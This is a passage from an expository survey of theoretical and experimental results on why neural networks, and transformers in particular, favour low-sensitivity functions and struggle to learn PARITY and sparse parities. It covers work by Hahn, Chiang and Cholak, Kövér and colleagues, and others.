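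The informal argument starts from an output of typical size 1. Flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount of at most about 2/√n. After h random flips, the changes add up to about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h is n/4. Choosing the most effective flip each time takes only about √(n/(8 ln n)) flips, because the largest of n normal changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one and all the chosen changes have the same sign.

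The exact theorem gives an average distance of at least √(n/(2π ln n)) to the nearest input with the opposite answer. In simulations, it took about n/3 random bit flips to change the answer. For a random function, the nearest such input is 1 flip away and it takes 2 random flips to change the answer, at any input length. The correlation formula gives an average sensitivity of at most about 0.64√n, slightly below MAJORITY's 0.80√n. At n = 784, this bound is about 18, compared with an average sensitivity of 392 for a random function.

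De Palma and colleagues also trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. On random pixel patterns, the average distance after training was still close to the theoretical value of 4.3. It was about 10.5 for test images that the networks classified correctly and 2.3 for those they got wrong.

They add that functions with such large distances all have low Kolmogorov complexity, but it is low only compared with the length of the full truth table. A function of 100 bits that is constant except on a random millionth of its inputs has an average distance of more than 3, against 1.9 for a random network, yet listing its exceptions takes about 3 × 10^25 bits. They also note that the chance of a random ReLU network computing PARITY is exponentially small in n, even though PARITY has a short program.

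### How random networks spread their weight over degrees

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, showed that the preference depends on the design of the network. The Fourier-Walsh coefficients of a very wide random network are independent normal numbers, and the variance μ(k) of each depends only on the number k of bits in its product. (These variances are the eigenvalues of the matrix that lists the covariances between the outputs, up to a constant factor.) There are C(n, k) products of k bits, so degree k receives an expected share of the total weight proportional to

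C(n, k) · μ(k)

For ReLU networks with two hidden layers and seven input bits, the constant term has more than 80 percent of the weight. When Yang and Salman drew 10,000 such networks, one function appeared more than 1,000 times. At least for these networks, then, sensitivity is low largely because the outputs are nearly constant.

Replacing ReLU with the S-shaped function erf and using larger weights removed the effect, and no function came up twice. In a 32-layer erf network, μ(k) is the same for all odd degrees and zero for even ones. Such a network is equally likely to compute any of the 2^64 functions whose output reverses when all seven bits flip, including FIRST and PARITY.

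A weaker rule holds for every activation function (the function, such as ReLU or erf, that each unit applies to its input):

μ(0) ≥ μ(2) ≥ μ(4) ≥ … and μ(1) ≥ μ(3) ≥ μ(5) ≥ …

A product of three bits therefore never has a larger expected weight than a single bit, but the two weights can be equal, as they are in the deep erf network.

These variances describe untrained networks and networks in which only the last layer is trained. When all layers of a very wide network are trained, a second set of variances plays the same role and usually gives more weight to high degrees. Yang and Salman checked this by training networks on polynomials of 128 bits. Training all layers worked better than training only the last one, except when the target was constant. Adding layers helped with higher degrees up to an optimal depth and hurt beyond that.

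### Activation functions and the size of the weights

Teney and colleagues ran similar tests on random networks with real-valued inputs, measuring how rapidly the output varies across a grid of points. ReLU networks produced slowly varying functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, larger weights or more layers made the functions far more complex.

Some transformer components limit complexity and others increase it. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size on complexity, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, increased complexity even in ReLU networks.

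The differences carried over to training. In one task the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three if the experimenters multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger when the label alternated faster.

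Another task paired handwritten digits with a band of colour, and both predicted the label during training. Networks with a small constant relied on the colour, the simpler cue. Increasing the constant, which strengthens the tendency towards complex functions, improved accuracy on the digits up to an intermediate value and reduced it beyond that.

Teney and colleagues tested whether networks end up simple only because they start simple. They started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training still didn't lead to complex solutions. This suggests that random weights are informative about training, wherever it starts, because they show which functions the architecture computes for most weight settings.

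## Why does attention struggle with functions that depend on every input bit?

Transformers usually fail to compute PARITY on long strings, whether they have random weights or have been trained. Some choices of weights do compute it, and two layers are enough. But on long strings, the known solutions either give the two possible answers nearly equal scores or rely on numbers that grow with the length of the string.

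### How much one bit can change

An attention head gives each position in the string a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum to get the attention weights. If the scores are equal, each of the n positions gets a weight of 1/n. If the head then averages the bits, written as 0 and 1, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.1 in a 10-bit string and by 0.001 in a 1,000-bit string.

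A head can also favour one position. Suppose the first position has a score of 2 and all the others have a score of 0. Since e² is about 7.4, the first position's attention weight is

7.4/(7.4 + 9) ≈ 0.45 for n = 10

7.4/(7.4 + 999) ≈ 0.007 for n = 1,000

Flipping the first bit changes the head's average less when the input is longer. With 1,000 positions, the first has 7.4 times the weight of any other, but that is only about 0.7% of the total because there are 999 others. More generally, if all scores lie between −A and A, no attention weight can exceed e^(2A)/(n − 1), where n is the number of positions. As long as the network's own weights and its position vectors stay bounded, A doesn't depend on n, so every attention weight shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

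*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that, for any fixed number of layers, flipping one input bit changes the vector at every other position by at most order 1/n, where n is the input length. The proof goes layer by layer. When bit i is flipped, the vector at position i may change by a fixed amount, because each layer adds its result to the position's old vector. If every other position has changed by at most order 1/n after some layer, then in the next layer each of these positions averages one vector that changed a lot, with an attention weight of order 1/n, and n − 1 vectors that changed by at most order 1/n, with weights that add up to at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most order 1/n, and the small network that follows multiplies this change by at most a constant.

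The attention weights also shift, but only by order 1/n in total, because only position i's score changes much. Hahn's written proof omits this shift, while the later version by Hahn and Rofin includes it. Either way, flipping an earlier bit changes the vector at the final position, where the model computes its answer, by at most a constant divided by n.

The constant grows quickly with the scores and the number of layers. For two layers with one head each, scores between −2 and 2, and small networks that don't magnify differences, Hahn's formula gives about 160 million times the distance between the vectors for 0 and 1. The theorem alone therefore excludes nothing at the lengths experimenters use, although the real effect can shrink much sooner, as it does in the one-head example. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, some transformer gives perfect answers up to that length,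 but its layers, heads or weights have to grow with the maximum.

### Hard attention and vanishing confidence

Hahn's strongest result concerns hard attention, a simplified model in which each head copies the vector with the highest score instead of averaging. For any hard-attention transformer and any share of the input, say 10 percent, one can set at most that share of the bits in any long enough string so that the output depends on only a fixed number of the others, regardless of the string's length.

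The proof sets the bits that produce very high attention scores, because the heads then ignore nearly everything else. After this step, each vector in the first layer depends on only a few input bits. The same argument works for the second layer, and so on to the last. Such a transformer cannot compute PARITY, because flipping an ignored bit changes the correct answer but not the output. The proof holds for weights of any size and unlimited numerical precision.

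A hard-attention transformer can still check whether a string contains only 1s by using a head that searches for a 0. Setting one bit to 0 makes the answer no regardless of the other bits, so the transformer can ignore them.

But the theorem also rules out MAJORITY, since setting 10 percent of the bits doesn't determine whether 0s or 1s are more common. Real transformers learn MAJORITY well, so hard attention is too restrictive a model of them. As Kozachinskiy and colleagues recount, Yiding Hao and colleagues later proved that hard-attention transformers without masking compute only functions in AC⁰, the class of functions that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. AC⁰ excludes both PARITY and MAJORITY.

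Soft attention is limited to the same class if the number of digits in each value stays fixed as strings get longer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a 2025 proof of this by London and Kanade. The average of n bits changes by only 1/n when the number of ones goes from n/2 to n/2 + 1, and representing that difference takes about log n digits.

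Hahn's result for soft attention limits how confident a model with unlimited precision can be in its predictions on long strings. The task is to predict the next symbol of a string that may end only after an even number of 1s. Flipping one earlier bit changes whether the string may end, but changes the model's probabilities by only order 1/n, where n is the string's length. On long strings, the model therefore makes nearly the same predictions after even and odd counts, and does no better than a model that ignores the count.

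This doesn't limit accuracy, because a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5001 is never wrong. Hahn notes that proving accuracy limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Recurrent networks don't have this difficulty, because the single bit of memory they need for PARITY has the same effect on the answer at any input length.

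### A transformer that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found weights with which a two-layer transformer computes PARITY exactly. The transformer counts the 1s, goes to the position with that number, and checks whether the position is odd or even. For example, the string 01101 with a start symbol at position 0 has length n = 6 and contains three 1s, so the transformer goes to position 3 and finds that it is odd.

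1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions. Every position receives the share of 1s, here 3/6.
2. The vector at position i also contains i/n. The small network compares this with the share of 1s and writes a mark of size 1/n at the one position where they match. Here it writes 1/6 at position 3.
3. In the second layer, two heads average the marks. One favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. With scores of +1 and −1, the first head gives position 3 an attention weight of 0.29 and the second gives it 0.04.
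4. The model subtracts the second average from the first. The result is (0.29 − 0.04)/6 ≈ 0.04, and a positive result means that the number of 1s is odd.

When n is even, the result is always

±2 · tanh(c)/n²

where c is the size of the scores in the second layer. Since tanh(c) is less than 1, the result is below 0.02 for n = 10 and below 0.000002 for n = 1,000. The corresponding probabilities for the correct answer are at most 0.505 and 0.5000005. The signal shrinks even faster than Hahn's bound requires, because it passes through two averages and each costs a factor of n. Chiang and Cholak's implementation still answered correctly on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

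### Restoring the signal with layer normalization

Layer normalization can magnify this tiny result. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that reduces the final vector to s, −s and zeros, where s is the result of the subtraction. Layer normalization then divides by the standard deviation, which turns s into ±√(d/2), where d is the number of entries, however small s was. The model can therefore be equally confident at every input length. Hahn's bound doesn't apply because it requires each step to magnify small differences by at most a fixed factor.

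In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the magnification to 1/√ε, or about 316 for the ε of 10⁻⁵ that Chiang and Cholak use in training. For a vector with 16 entries, layer normalization then turns s = 0.02 into 2.6, close to the maximum of 2.8, but turns s = 0.000002 into only 0.0006.

Kövér and colleagues proved that if ε is above zero and the weights are bounded, no transformer can compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin at all input lengths. They also showed that the number of different functions an architecture can compute with that margin has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n.

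Like Hahn's theorem, this one describes very long strings. For two layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound on one bit's influence includes a factor of about 10¹⁰ from layer normalization alone. Whether a theorem shows transformers to be powerful or weak can therefore depend on ε, a constant included for numerical reasons. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that layer normalization can drastically change what transformers express, depending on how one models it.

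### Scores that grow with the length

FIRST depends on only one bit, but the one-head example shows why it also becomes harder on long strings. For the first position to keep half the attention weight, its score must exceed the others by ln(n − 1), which is 2.2 for n = 10 and 6.9 for n = 1,000. If this gap stays fixed as n grows and the other positions contribute even a little to the result, their combined contribution can eventually outweigh that of the first bit.

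Chiang and Cholak observed this failure in training. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The remedy was to multiply all attention scores by ln n. A score of 1 then becomes ln n, and the first position's attention weight is

n/(n + n − 1) = n/(2n − 1)

which is just above one half at every length. With this change, transformers trained on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 all reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000.

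The change also improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when models were trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, raising BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

For PARITY, larger scores can help with the step that finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s, though they can't give every bit more weight, because the attention weights always add up to 1. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use larger scores for this step in a four-layer transformer with soft attention and no layer normalization. The correct position's score exceeds all the others by order n⁶, so that position receives almost all the attention weight. The output stays within about 0.1 of +1 or −1 even on very long strings.

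Earlier constructions had other drawbacks. Chiang and Cholak's position vectors contain i/n, so they change with the string's length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) avoids this by adding a third layer, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that it gives no bound on how fast its position vectors grow. It also doesn't work with causal masking, the rule in most language models that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. A two-layer version in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) works with causal masking but needs hard attention and ε = 0.

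The four-layer version has none of these drawbacks, but it needs very large and precise numbers. Its position vectors contain i¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, its scores would have to be accurate to about nine significant digits at that length, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven.

### Why one layer isn't enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a single layer can't compute PARITY, even with unlimited precision and scores of any size. They showed that any function a one-layer transformer of fixed size computes has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, whereas PARITY's is n.

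Only the attention at the final position matters in a one-layer transformer. If the final bit is held fixed, each other input bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of a head's weighted average and one of two fixed amounts to the denominator. Each head's output is therefore a ratio of weighted sums of the bits. The rest of the model performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so its answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree doesn't grow with the input length n. A theorem that Daniel Kane published in 2014 bounds the average sensitivity of each sign by √n times a power of log n. Because the number of signs is fixed, adding their bounds gives a bound of the same order for the whole model.

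A single layer computes MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is of order √n, so the bound can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. It applies to the model's answers, whereas Hahn's result for soft attention concerns the model's confidence in them.

### Why representability doesn't predict learning

Two layers escape this limit because one majority vote can use the results of others. Hahn and Rofin give a short rule for PARITY that does this. For each 1 in the string, the rule checks whether more than half of all the 1s have appeared up to and including that position. The total is odd exactly when the answer is yes for more than half of the 1s. With three 1s, the answers are no, yes, yes, so the yeses have a majority. With four, they are no, no, yes, yes, which is a tie. Each vote has an average sensitivity of order √n, but combined they compute PARITY, which has an average sensitivity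 of n.

PARITY is easy to write in RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and easy to build as a circuit of majority gates. Theorists have proposed both RASP and these circuits as descriptions of what transformers can do, but under either one, PARITY should be about as easy as MAJORITY. Description length in RASP doesn't explain why PARITY is harder to learn, since its program is only slightly longer. Hahn and Rofin don't rule out some role for program length, and the result may depend on the language. They mention a suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, may have no program for PARITY.

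The 1/n bound has the opposite problem, because it groups functions that transformers learn easily with those they don't learn. It applies to PARITY, but equally to FIRST, which transformers learn well. Kövér and colleagues' theorem for ε above zero even covers MAJORITY, because going from 501 ones to 500 in a 1,001-bit input changes the average by only 1/1,001.

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of this kind on 19 tasks. They trained four-layer transformers on inputs of size 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples, and counted a task as solved when accuracy came at least 90 percent of the way from chance to perfect. The theory based on threshold-gate circuits, under which PARITY is easy, predicted 10 of the 19 outcomes correctly. The most accurate theory, with 16 correct predictions, was based on C-RASP, a language that can't express PARITY and whose programs can only count the positions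 so far that meet a condition and compare such counts. Predictions that a task is hard were generally more reliable than predictions that it is easy, because showing that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them.

Hahn and Rofin's theory, one of the seven, predicts that a function is hard to learn when its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n. Its predictions were correct for six of the nine tasks it applied to, including PARITY, the only one it predicted would be hard. Transformers learned the parity of a few fixed positions but failed when the input listed which positions to use, even though few bits matter in that task too. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that a function is easy to learn.

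The small transformers failed to fit even their training data on PARITY. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the obstacle is in training, not a lack of suitable weights. Five pretrained language models, answering without intermediate reasoning, solved neither PARITY nor MAJORITY at 128 bits. The small transformers did learn MAJORITY, so data and training must matter as well as architecture.

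Chiang and Cholak, too, couldn't train a transformer to compute PARITY, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors as their exact solution. To see why, they varied one weight in that solution, the one that computes the share of 1s. The error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of returning to the solution. If a string has 500 ones, making this weight 0.2 percent too large changes the count to 501, which reverses the answer. Hahn and Rofin later proved that every transformer that computes such a sensitive function is fragile in this way on long inputs.

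## Why is training unlikely to reach highly sensitive functions?

A transformer can make its answer depend strongly on every bit of a long string by using large weights or by letting layer normalization magnify tiny differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that PARITY requires larger weights or more magnification as strings get longer, and that a slight change to the weights then ruins the solution. Training would therefore have to find such a solution almost exactly.

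### Large weights or a large blowup

If the entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.01, layer normalization magnifies differences a hundredfold. The layer-norm blowup of an input multiplies these factors over all layers, taking the largest factor at any position in each layer. (The formal definition adds 1 to each factor.) A constant C measures the size of the weights. It grows exponentially with the weights behind the attention scores in every layer after the first. The theorem states:

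C · (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n ln n) − H/n

Here n is the input length and H is the number of attention heads in a layer, so the last term hardly matters on long strings. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so the right-hand side is about √(n/ln n), or 4.7 for n = 100 and 33 for n = 10,000. For MAJORITY it is about 0.8/√(ln n), and for FIRST it is smaller, so neither C nor the average blowup has to grow with n for these two functions. MAJORITY does need a large blowup on near-ties, where flipping a single bit has to reverse the answer. A version of the theorem for individual inputs gives a blowup of order n^(1/4) there, up to logarithmic factors.

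FIRST counts as hard under the older 1/n bound but not under this result, because C leaves out the first layer's attention scores. If a first-layer head strongly favours 1s and the string contains only 0s, every bit matters, because flipping any one draws nearly all the attention to it. But about half the bits of a typical string are 1s, and no single one of them matters much. Hahn and Rofin proved that on all but a fraction H/n² of inputs, the shifts in a first-layer head's attention from the n single-bit flips add up to at most order log n, however large the scores are. A transformer's first-layer scores can therefore grow with ln n, as FIRST requires, without increasing C.

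The inequality excludes nothing at the input lengths experimenters use. For two heads and vectors with 128 entries, the paper's formula makes C larger than 100,000 whatever the weights are, and the right-hand side for PARITY reaches that value only when the input is hundreds of billions of bits long.

The trade-off itself appears at much shorter input lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Those with smaller weights had larger blowups. PARITY looked like the other functions on 5-bit strings, but on strings of 10, 15 and 20 bits it needed larger weights than they did at the same blowup. The true constants are probably far smaller than those in the proof.

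### Why a small change ruins the solution

Sharpness measures how much a network's outputs change when its weights move slightly in a random direction. To compute it, move all the weights together by a small distance ρ, square the change in the output, and average over inputs and directions. The second theorem says that for a transformer with outputs of ±1,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − a small error

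in the limit of long inputs. The error shrinks exponentially with d, the number of entries in each vector, and d must be more than 12 times the number of layers. LLaMA 7B, with 4,096 entries and 32 layers, easily meets this condition.

For PARITY the bound is close to 1, the mean squared error of a model that outputs 0 for every input. However small ρ is, the altered transformers do about as badly as that model, on average, once the inputs are long enough. The required length depends on ρ, because at any fixed length a small enough change does no harm.

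The proof first shows that a random change destroys the blowup. In Chiang and Cholak's solution for PARITY, the final vector contains s, −s and zeros, and the sign of s gives the answer. With 1,000 bits, s is at most about 0.000002 in size, and layer normalization magnifies it to a few units. A small random change in the network's bias terms would add numbers of about 0.001 to the entries. The standard deviation would rise to about 0.001, so normalization would magnify everything only a thousandfold. The added numbers, which are the same for every input, would become about 1 in size, while s would become about 0.002, so flipping a bit would hardly change the output. With 10 bits, s is about 0.02, and the same random change would not alter the answer.

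A random change could preserve a large blowup only if it almost exactly cancelled a vector in every entry, which is extremely unlikely when the vector has many dimensions. In 127 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has only 2^(−127) of its volume. The probability remains tiny even when summed over all n positions, for the input and each of its n neighbours. Once the blowup is limited, the first theorem bounds the altered transformer's average sensitivity by order n^(1/2 + 6L/d), apart from logarithmic factors, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of entries in each vector. The exponent is below 1 when d exceeds 12L. For two layers and 128 entries, it is 0.59.

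The rest of the proof uses the identity that equates average sensitivity with the weighted average size of a function's products. If this average grows more slowly than n, almost no weight can remain on products of more than, say, n/100 bits. The altered transformer has therefore lost nearly all of its large products, and its squared distance from the original is at least the weight the original had on them. PARITY has all its weight on the product of n bits. For other functions, this weight is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, once the cutoff is a small enough fraction of n. (The published proof uses a higher cutoff, which costs a factor of up to 2.)

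Hahn and Rofin present this as a bound on the degree profile and as support for the preference for low degree that Abbe and colleagues observed. The theorem supports only part of that preference. It shows that a transformer is fragile if it puts substantial weight on products whose number of variables grows in proportion to n, but it gives no reason to prefer x₁ to x₁x₂x₃, because on long inputs both have an average sensitivity that is tiny compared with n.

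The theorem also implies that a transformer trained on short strings could come very close to an exact solution for PARITY and still fail on long enough strings. The bound holds on average even when one measures sharpness only on a random training set. So on long inputs, a flat minimum of the training error can't belong to a highly sensitive function, even if no two training strings differ by only one bit. If gradient descent tends to find flat minima, this would explain why transformers trained on random labels end up with low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence for this tendency but don't prove it.

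### Sharpness in trained transformers

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformer encoders, in which every position can use all the others, on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The target functions were PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN (the average of all the bits, which has average sensitivity 1/n). For each function and string length, they did ten runs with different starting weights. They kept only the runs that learned the function almost perfectly, then added random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each weight.

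For PARITY, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit and was close to 1 at 30 bits. For MAJORITY it rose by 0.0018 per bit, about 28 times more slowly, and for FIRST and MEAN it barely changed. On longer strings, where training on PARITY was no longer feasible, MAJORITY's sharpness kept increasing while FIRST's showed no clear trend. The experiments on longer strings used vectors with four entries, so their sharpness values aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

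In 39 successful training runs on PARITY of 25 bits, the error stayed high for a long time and then fell suddenly. Sharpness jumped at the same moment, and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. Afterwards, weight decay shrank the weights while the blowup grew, as the trade-off predicts. Sharpness then fell, but after 100,000 steps it was still well above its level for insensitive functions.

Another experiment used ten random functions of 10 bits. Transformers were trained on the outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings and then labelled all of them. Random guesses on the unseen strings would have left the average sensitivity near 5, its value for a random function. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples. New transformers trained on the full table of a completed function also had lower sharpness than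 those trained on the full table of the original. Because sensitivity and sharpness fell together, the experiment can't show that low sharpness caused the transformers to learn these functions.

### Flat solutions for sparse functions

Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that solutions for highly sensitive functions are sharp, but it doesn't show that any other function has a flat one. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) constructed fairly flat solutions for functions with only a few products, each of only a few bits. They assumed that all the products have the same number of bits, D, and positive coefficients.

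Their transformer has no layer normalization. Its first attention layer uses scores that grow with ln n to give each of the D bits in a product a weight of about 1/D. A small network converts the resulting share of ones into a parity, and a second attention layer adds up the products. The sharpness at this solution, meaning the sum of the second derivatives of the error with respect to each weight, is at most of order ωD³, where ω is the number of products. Sharpness increases with D because the small network has to switch between its two output values whenever the share of ones changes by 1/D. The bound doesn't depend on n unless D or ω does. For PARITY, where D = n, the bound grows like n³, but it is only an upper bound, so PARITY may not require that much sharpness.

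The paper uses this construction to derive a guarantee for new inputs through PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new data if its training error stays low when its weights are randomly changed. The guarantee assumes that training finds a solution with weights no larger and a minimum no sharper than in the construction. For ten products of two bits each on 20-bit strings, the guarantee becomes informative at 8,192 examples if part of the bound is estimated by measurement. The purely mathematical version needs about 2 billion examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

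Lintilhac and Shaikh found that trained transformers had weights and sharpness about a hundred times lower than those of their construction, which makes the assumption plausible. But the argument starts from a network that already fits the training data, so it doesn't show how hard such a network is to find.

### Inputs that no single flip affects

Kövér and colleagues used the same blowup argument to study the share of weight settings that compute a function. They looked at the function's sensitivity profile rather than its average sensitivity, and in particular at how many inputs have sensitivity zero, where no single flip changes the output. PARITY, FIRST and the parity of any other fixed set of bits have no such inputs. MAJORITY has sensitivity zero on every input except those next to a tie.

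They drew all the weights at random from a bounded range and set ε, the small constant inside layer normalization, to zero, so that the blowup has no upper limit. They required each answer to clear a fixed margin. Their theorem says that, with probability 1, the transformer has at least

n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n.

The proof starts with one string and its neighbours, on which the blowup is very unlikely to be large. The effect of a flip therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, though possibly very slowly. Once the effect is smaller than the margin, a flip no longer changes the answer. Exceptions are so improbable that the argument works for many strings at once. Their probabilities have a finite sum over all lengths, so with probability 1 exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

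It follows that the weight settings that compute PARITY at every length have measure zero, like a line in a plane, so random weights fall in this set with probability zero. The same is true of sparse parities and FIRST.

FIRST needs first-layer attention scores that grow with ln n. Hahn and Rofin allow this growth, but Kövér and colleagues keep the same weights at all lengths. The result for FIRST therefore doesn't contradict Hahn and Rofin's theorems, which don't count it as hard.

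A comparison with random functions tests whether the result merely reflects how common insensitive functions are. Only about 63 percent of uniformly random functions have any input of sensitivity zero, and the average number of such inputs per function is one. For a transformer with two layers and 128 entries, the theorem guarantees about n^26.75 such inputs once strings are long enough.

That figure also sets a lower bound on "sufficiently large" n. At n = 100, the length in most of the paper's experiments, n^26.75 is more than 10^53, but there are only about 10^30 strings of that length. For this architecture, the guarantee can't hold until strings have just over 200 bits, and the proof gives no upper limit on the length at which it starts to hold.

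### Is MAJORITY an exception?

MAJORITY has far more zero-sensitivity inputs than the theorem requires, and transformers learn it well. Kövér and colleagues therefore conjecture that the set of weights computing it has positive volume.

The conjecture seems to conflict with the paper's proof, which applies to any string chosen in advance. For MAJORITY, the string chosen at each length can be a near-tie, where some flips must change the answer. But if the vectors have more than about four entries per layer, the probability that a flip changes a random transformer's answer on the chosen string approaches zero as strings grow. MAJORITY would therefore have measure zero too, as would every function that stays non-constant on long inputs.

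MAJORITY can become fragile as inputs grow very long and still be easy in practice. Suppose a small change in the weights shifts a transformer's estimate of the share of ones by 0.001. With 1,001 bits, this adds about one extra 1, which reverses PARITY on every input but changes MAJORITY on only about 2.5 percent of inputs. The same shift changes MAJORITY on about 8 percent of inputs with 10,001 bits, and on nearly half with a million. An error of size ρ in the share of ones therefore disrupts PARITY at a length of about 1/ρ, but MAJORITY only at about 1/ρ². This fits the slow rise in MAJORITY's sharpness that Hahn and Rofin measured.

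### From zero volume to failed training

Kövér and colleagues call functions like PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable". They argue that the weights computing these functions form a set of measure zero, so training can't return them if it resembles guess and check. They acknowledge that training isn't exactly like this and that the result holds only for long enough inputs.

A further gap in the argument is that the measure-zero set contains the weights that are correct at every length, whereas an experiment usually tests one length. If a transformer computes FIRST on all 100-bit strings with some margin, slightly different weights compute it too, so the set of weights that compute FIRST at that length has positive volume. Kövér and colleagues' own transformers learned FIRST at that length.

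Gradient descent can reach a solution even if the set of solutions has measure zero. For example, when it fits a straight line to scattered points, only one pair of slope and intercept minimizes the error. That pair has measure zero among all possible pairs, but gradient descent converges to it because the error decreases steadily toward it.

Sharpness has the same limitation, since it describes the area around a solution, not the path training takes to it. Training would easily find a narrow minimum at the end of a long, steady slope. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorems concern the loss landscape (the error as a function of the weights), not the course of training, and the transformers they trained reached sharp minima for PARITY on up to 30 bits.

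Their theorems also cover only encoders, not the transformers with causal masking behind most language models. Altabaa and colleagues did use causal masking, and their transformers failed to learn PARITY even on 8-bit strings. Although they trained on 65,536 examples and there are only 256 possible strings, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent across five runs. They suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining the failure. But a theorem about very long inputs can't explain a failure on 8 bits, a length at which Hahn and Rofin's encoders succeeded. The masking, the encoding of positions or the training settings must have contributed.

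### The cost of finding the relevant bits

Sparse parities can be hard to learn for a different reason. If the label is the parity of 4 hidden bits among 40, there are 91,390 possible sets of four. A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right one, because each example rules out about half of the wrong sets. But a learner can't approach the answer gradually by checking how well its guesses predict the labels, because the parity of a set with three of the four correct bits has zero correlation with the label, just like the parity of a set with none.

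*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that each step of gradient descent uses an average over examples, which is never exact. A learner that relies on such noisy averages needs about n^k of them to find k hidden bits among n. With a constant level of noise, the number of computational steps gradient descent needs is at least n to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. If all the labels are correct, solving a system of linear equations avoids this limit and finds the hidden bits quickly. If some labels are wrong, researchers believe that every method needs about as many steps as gradient descent.

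In experiments with up to 30 bits, 2 to 4 of them relevant, many kinds of network came close to this limit, including fully connected networks and, with more careful settings, transformers. Each kind found the relevant bits within 100,000 steps in at least 20 percent of runs, for at least one learning rate. As with 25-bit PARITY, the error typically stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so a sudden drop alone is not a sign of high sensitivity.

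Barak and colleagues showed that the networks' weights were making progress during the long plateau, before it showed in the error, rather than searching at random. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early by luck, but none of a million runs did.

This progress comes from larger weight changes on the k hidden bits, which already appear in the first training step. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are all +1, it is active when MAJORITY returns +1. Gradient descent changes the weight of bit i in proportion to the average of the label times xᵢ, counting inputs where the unit is inactive as 0. The label is the product of the k hidden bits, so multiplying it by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is hidden and k + 1 bits otherwise. The average is half of MAJORITY's coefficient on that product, and these coefficients are larger for products of few bits than for products of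 slightly more.

With 101 bits, two of them hidden, the average has a magnitude of about 0.04 for the hidden bits and 0.0004 for the others. With four hidden bits, it is only 0.0004 even for the hidden ones. Distinguishing 0.04 from random variation takes several hundred examples, but 0.0004 takes several million. Later steps amplify the difference between the hidden bits and the others until the network depends mainly on the hidden ones.

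The search gets harder as the number of possible sets grows, whereas the sharpness in Hahn and Rofin's theorem grows with average sensitivity. PARITY of all 40 bits has the highest possible sensitivity, but a learner whose architecture treats every bit alike has no set to search for. This may be why LSTMs learned it easily in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments. The parity of 4 bits among 40 has an average sensitivity of only 4, but the learner has to find the right set. Transformers learned this function and LSTMs didn't. The parity of 20 bits among 40 has both high sensitivity and about 138 billion possible sets.

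Transformers learn FIRST reliably, but in Kövér and colleagues' experiments their results on sparse parities resembled those on full PARITY. The difficulty of the search also explains this difference, since an input of 100 bits has 100 candidates for a single relevant bit but about 75 million possible sets of five. The number of insensitive inputs can't explain it, because neither FIRST nor a parity of five bits has any input of sensitivity zero.

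Altabaa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fixed the number of relevant bits and lengthened the strings. Their transformers learned sparse parities on short strings, but at each length from 64 bits upwards, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. The average sensitivity of these parities does not change with length, while the number of possible sets of relevant bits grows.

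## What does a trained network assume about inputs of a kind it never saw?

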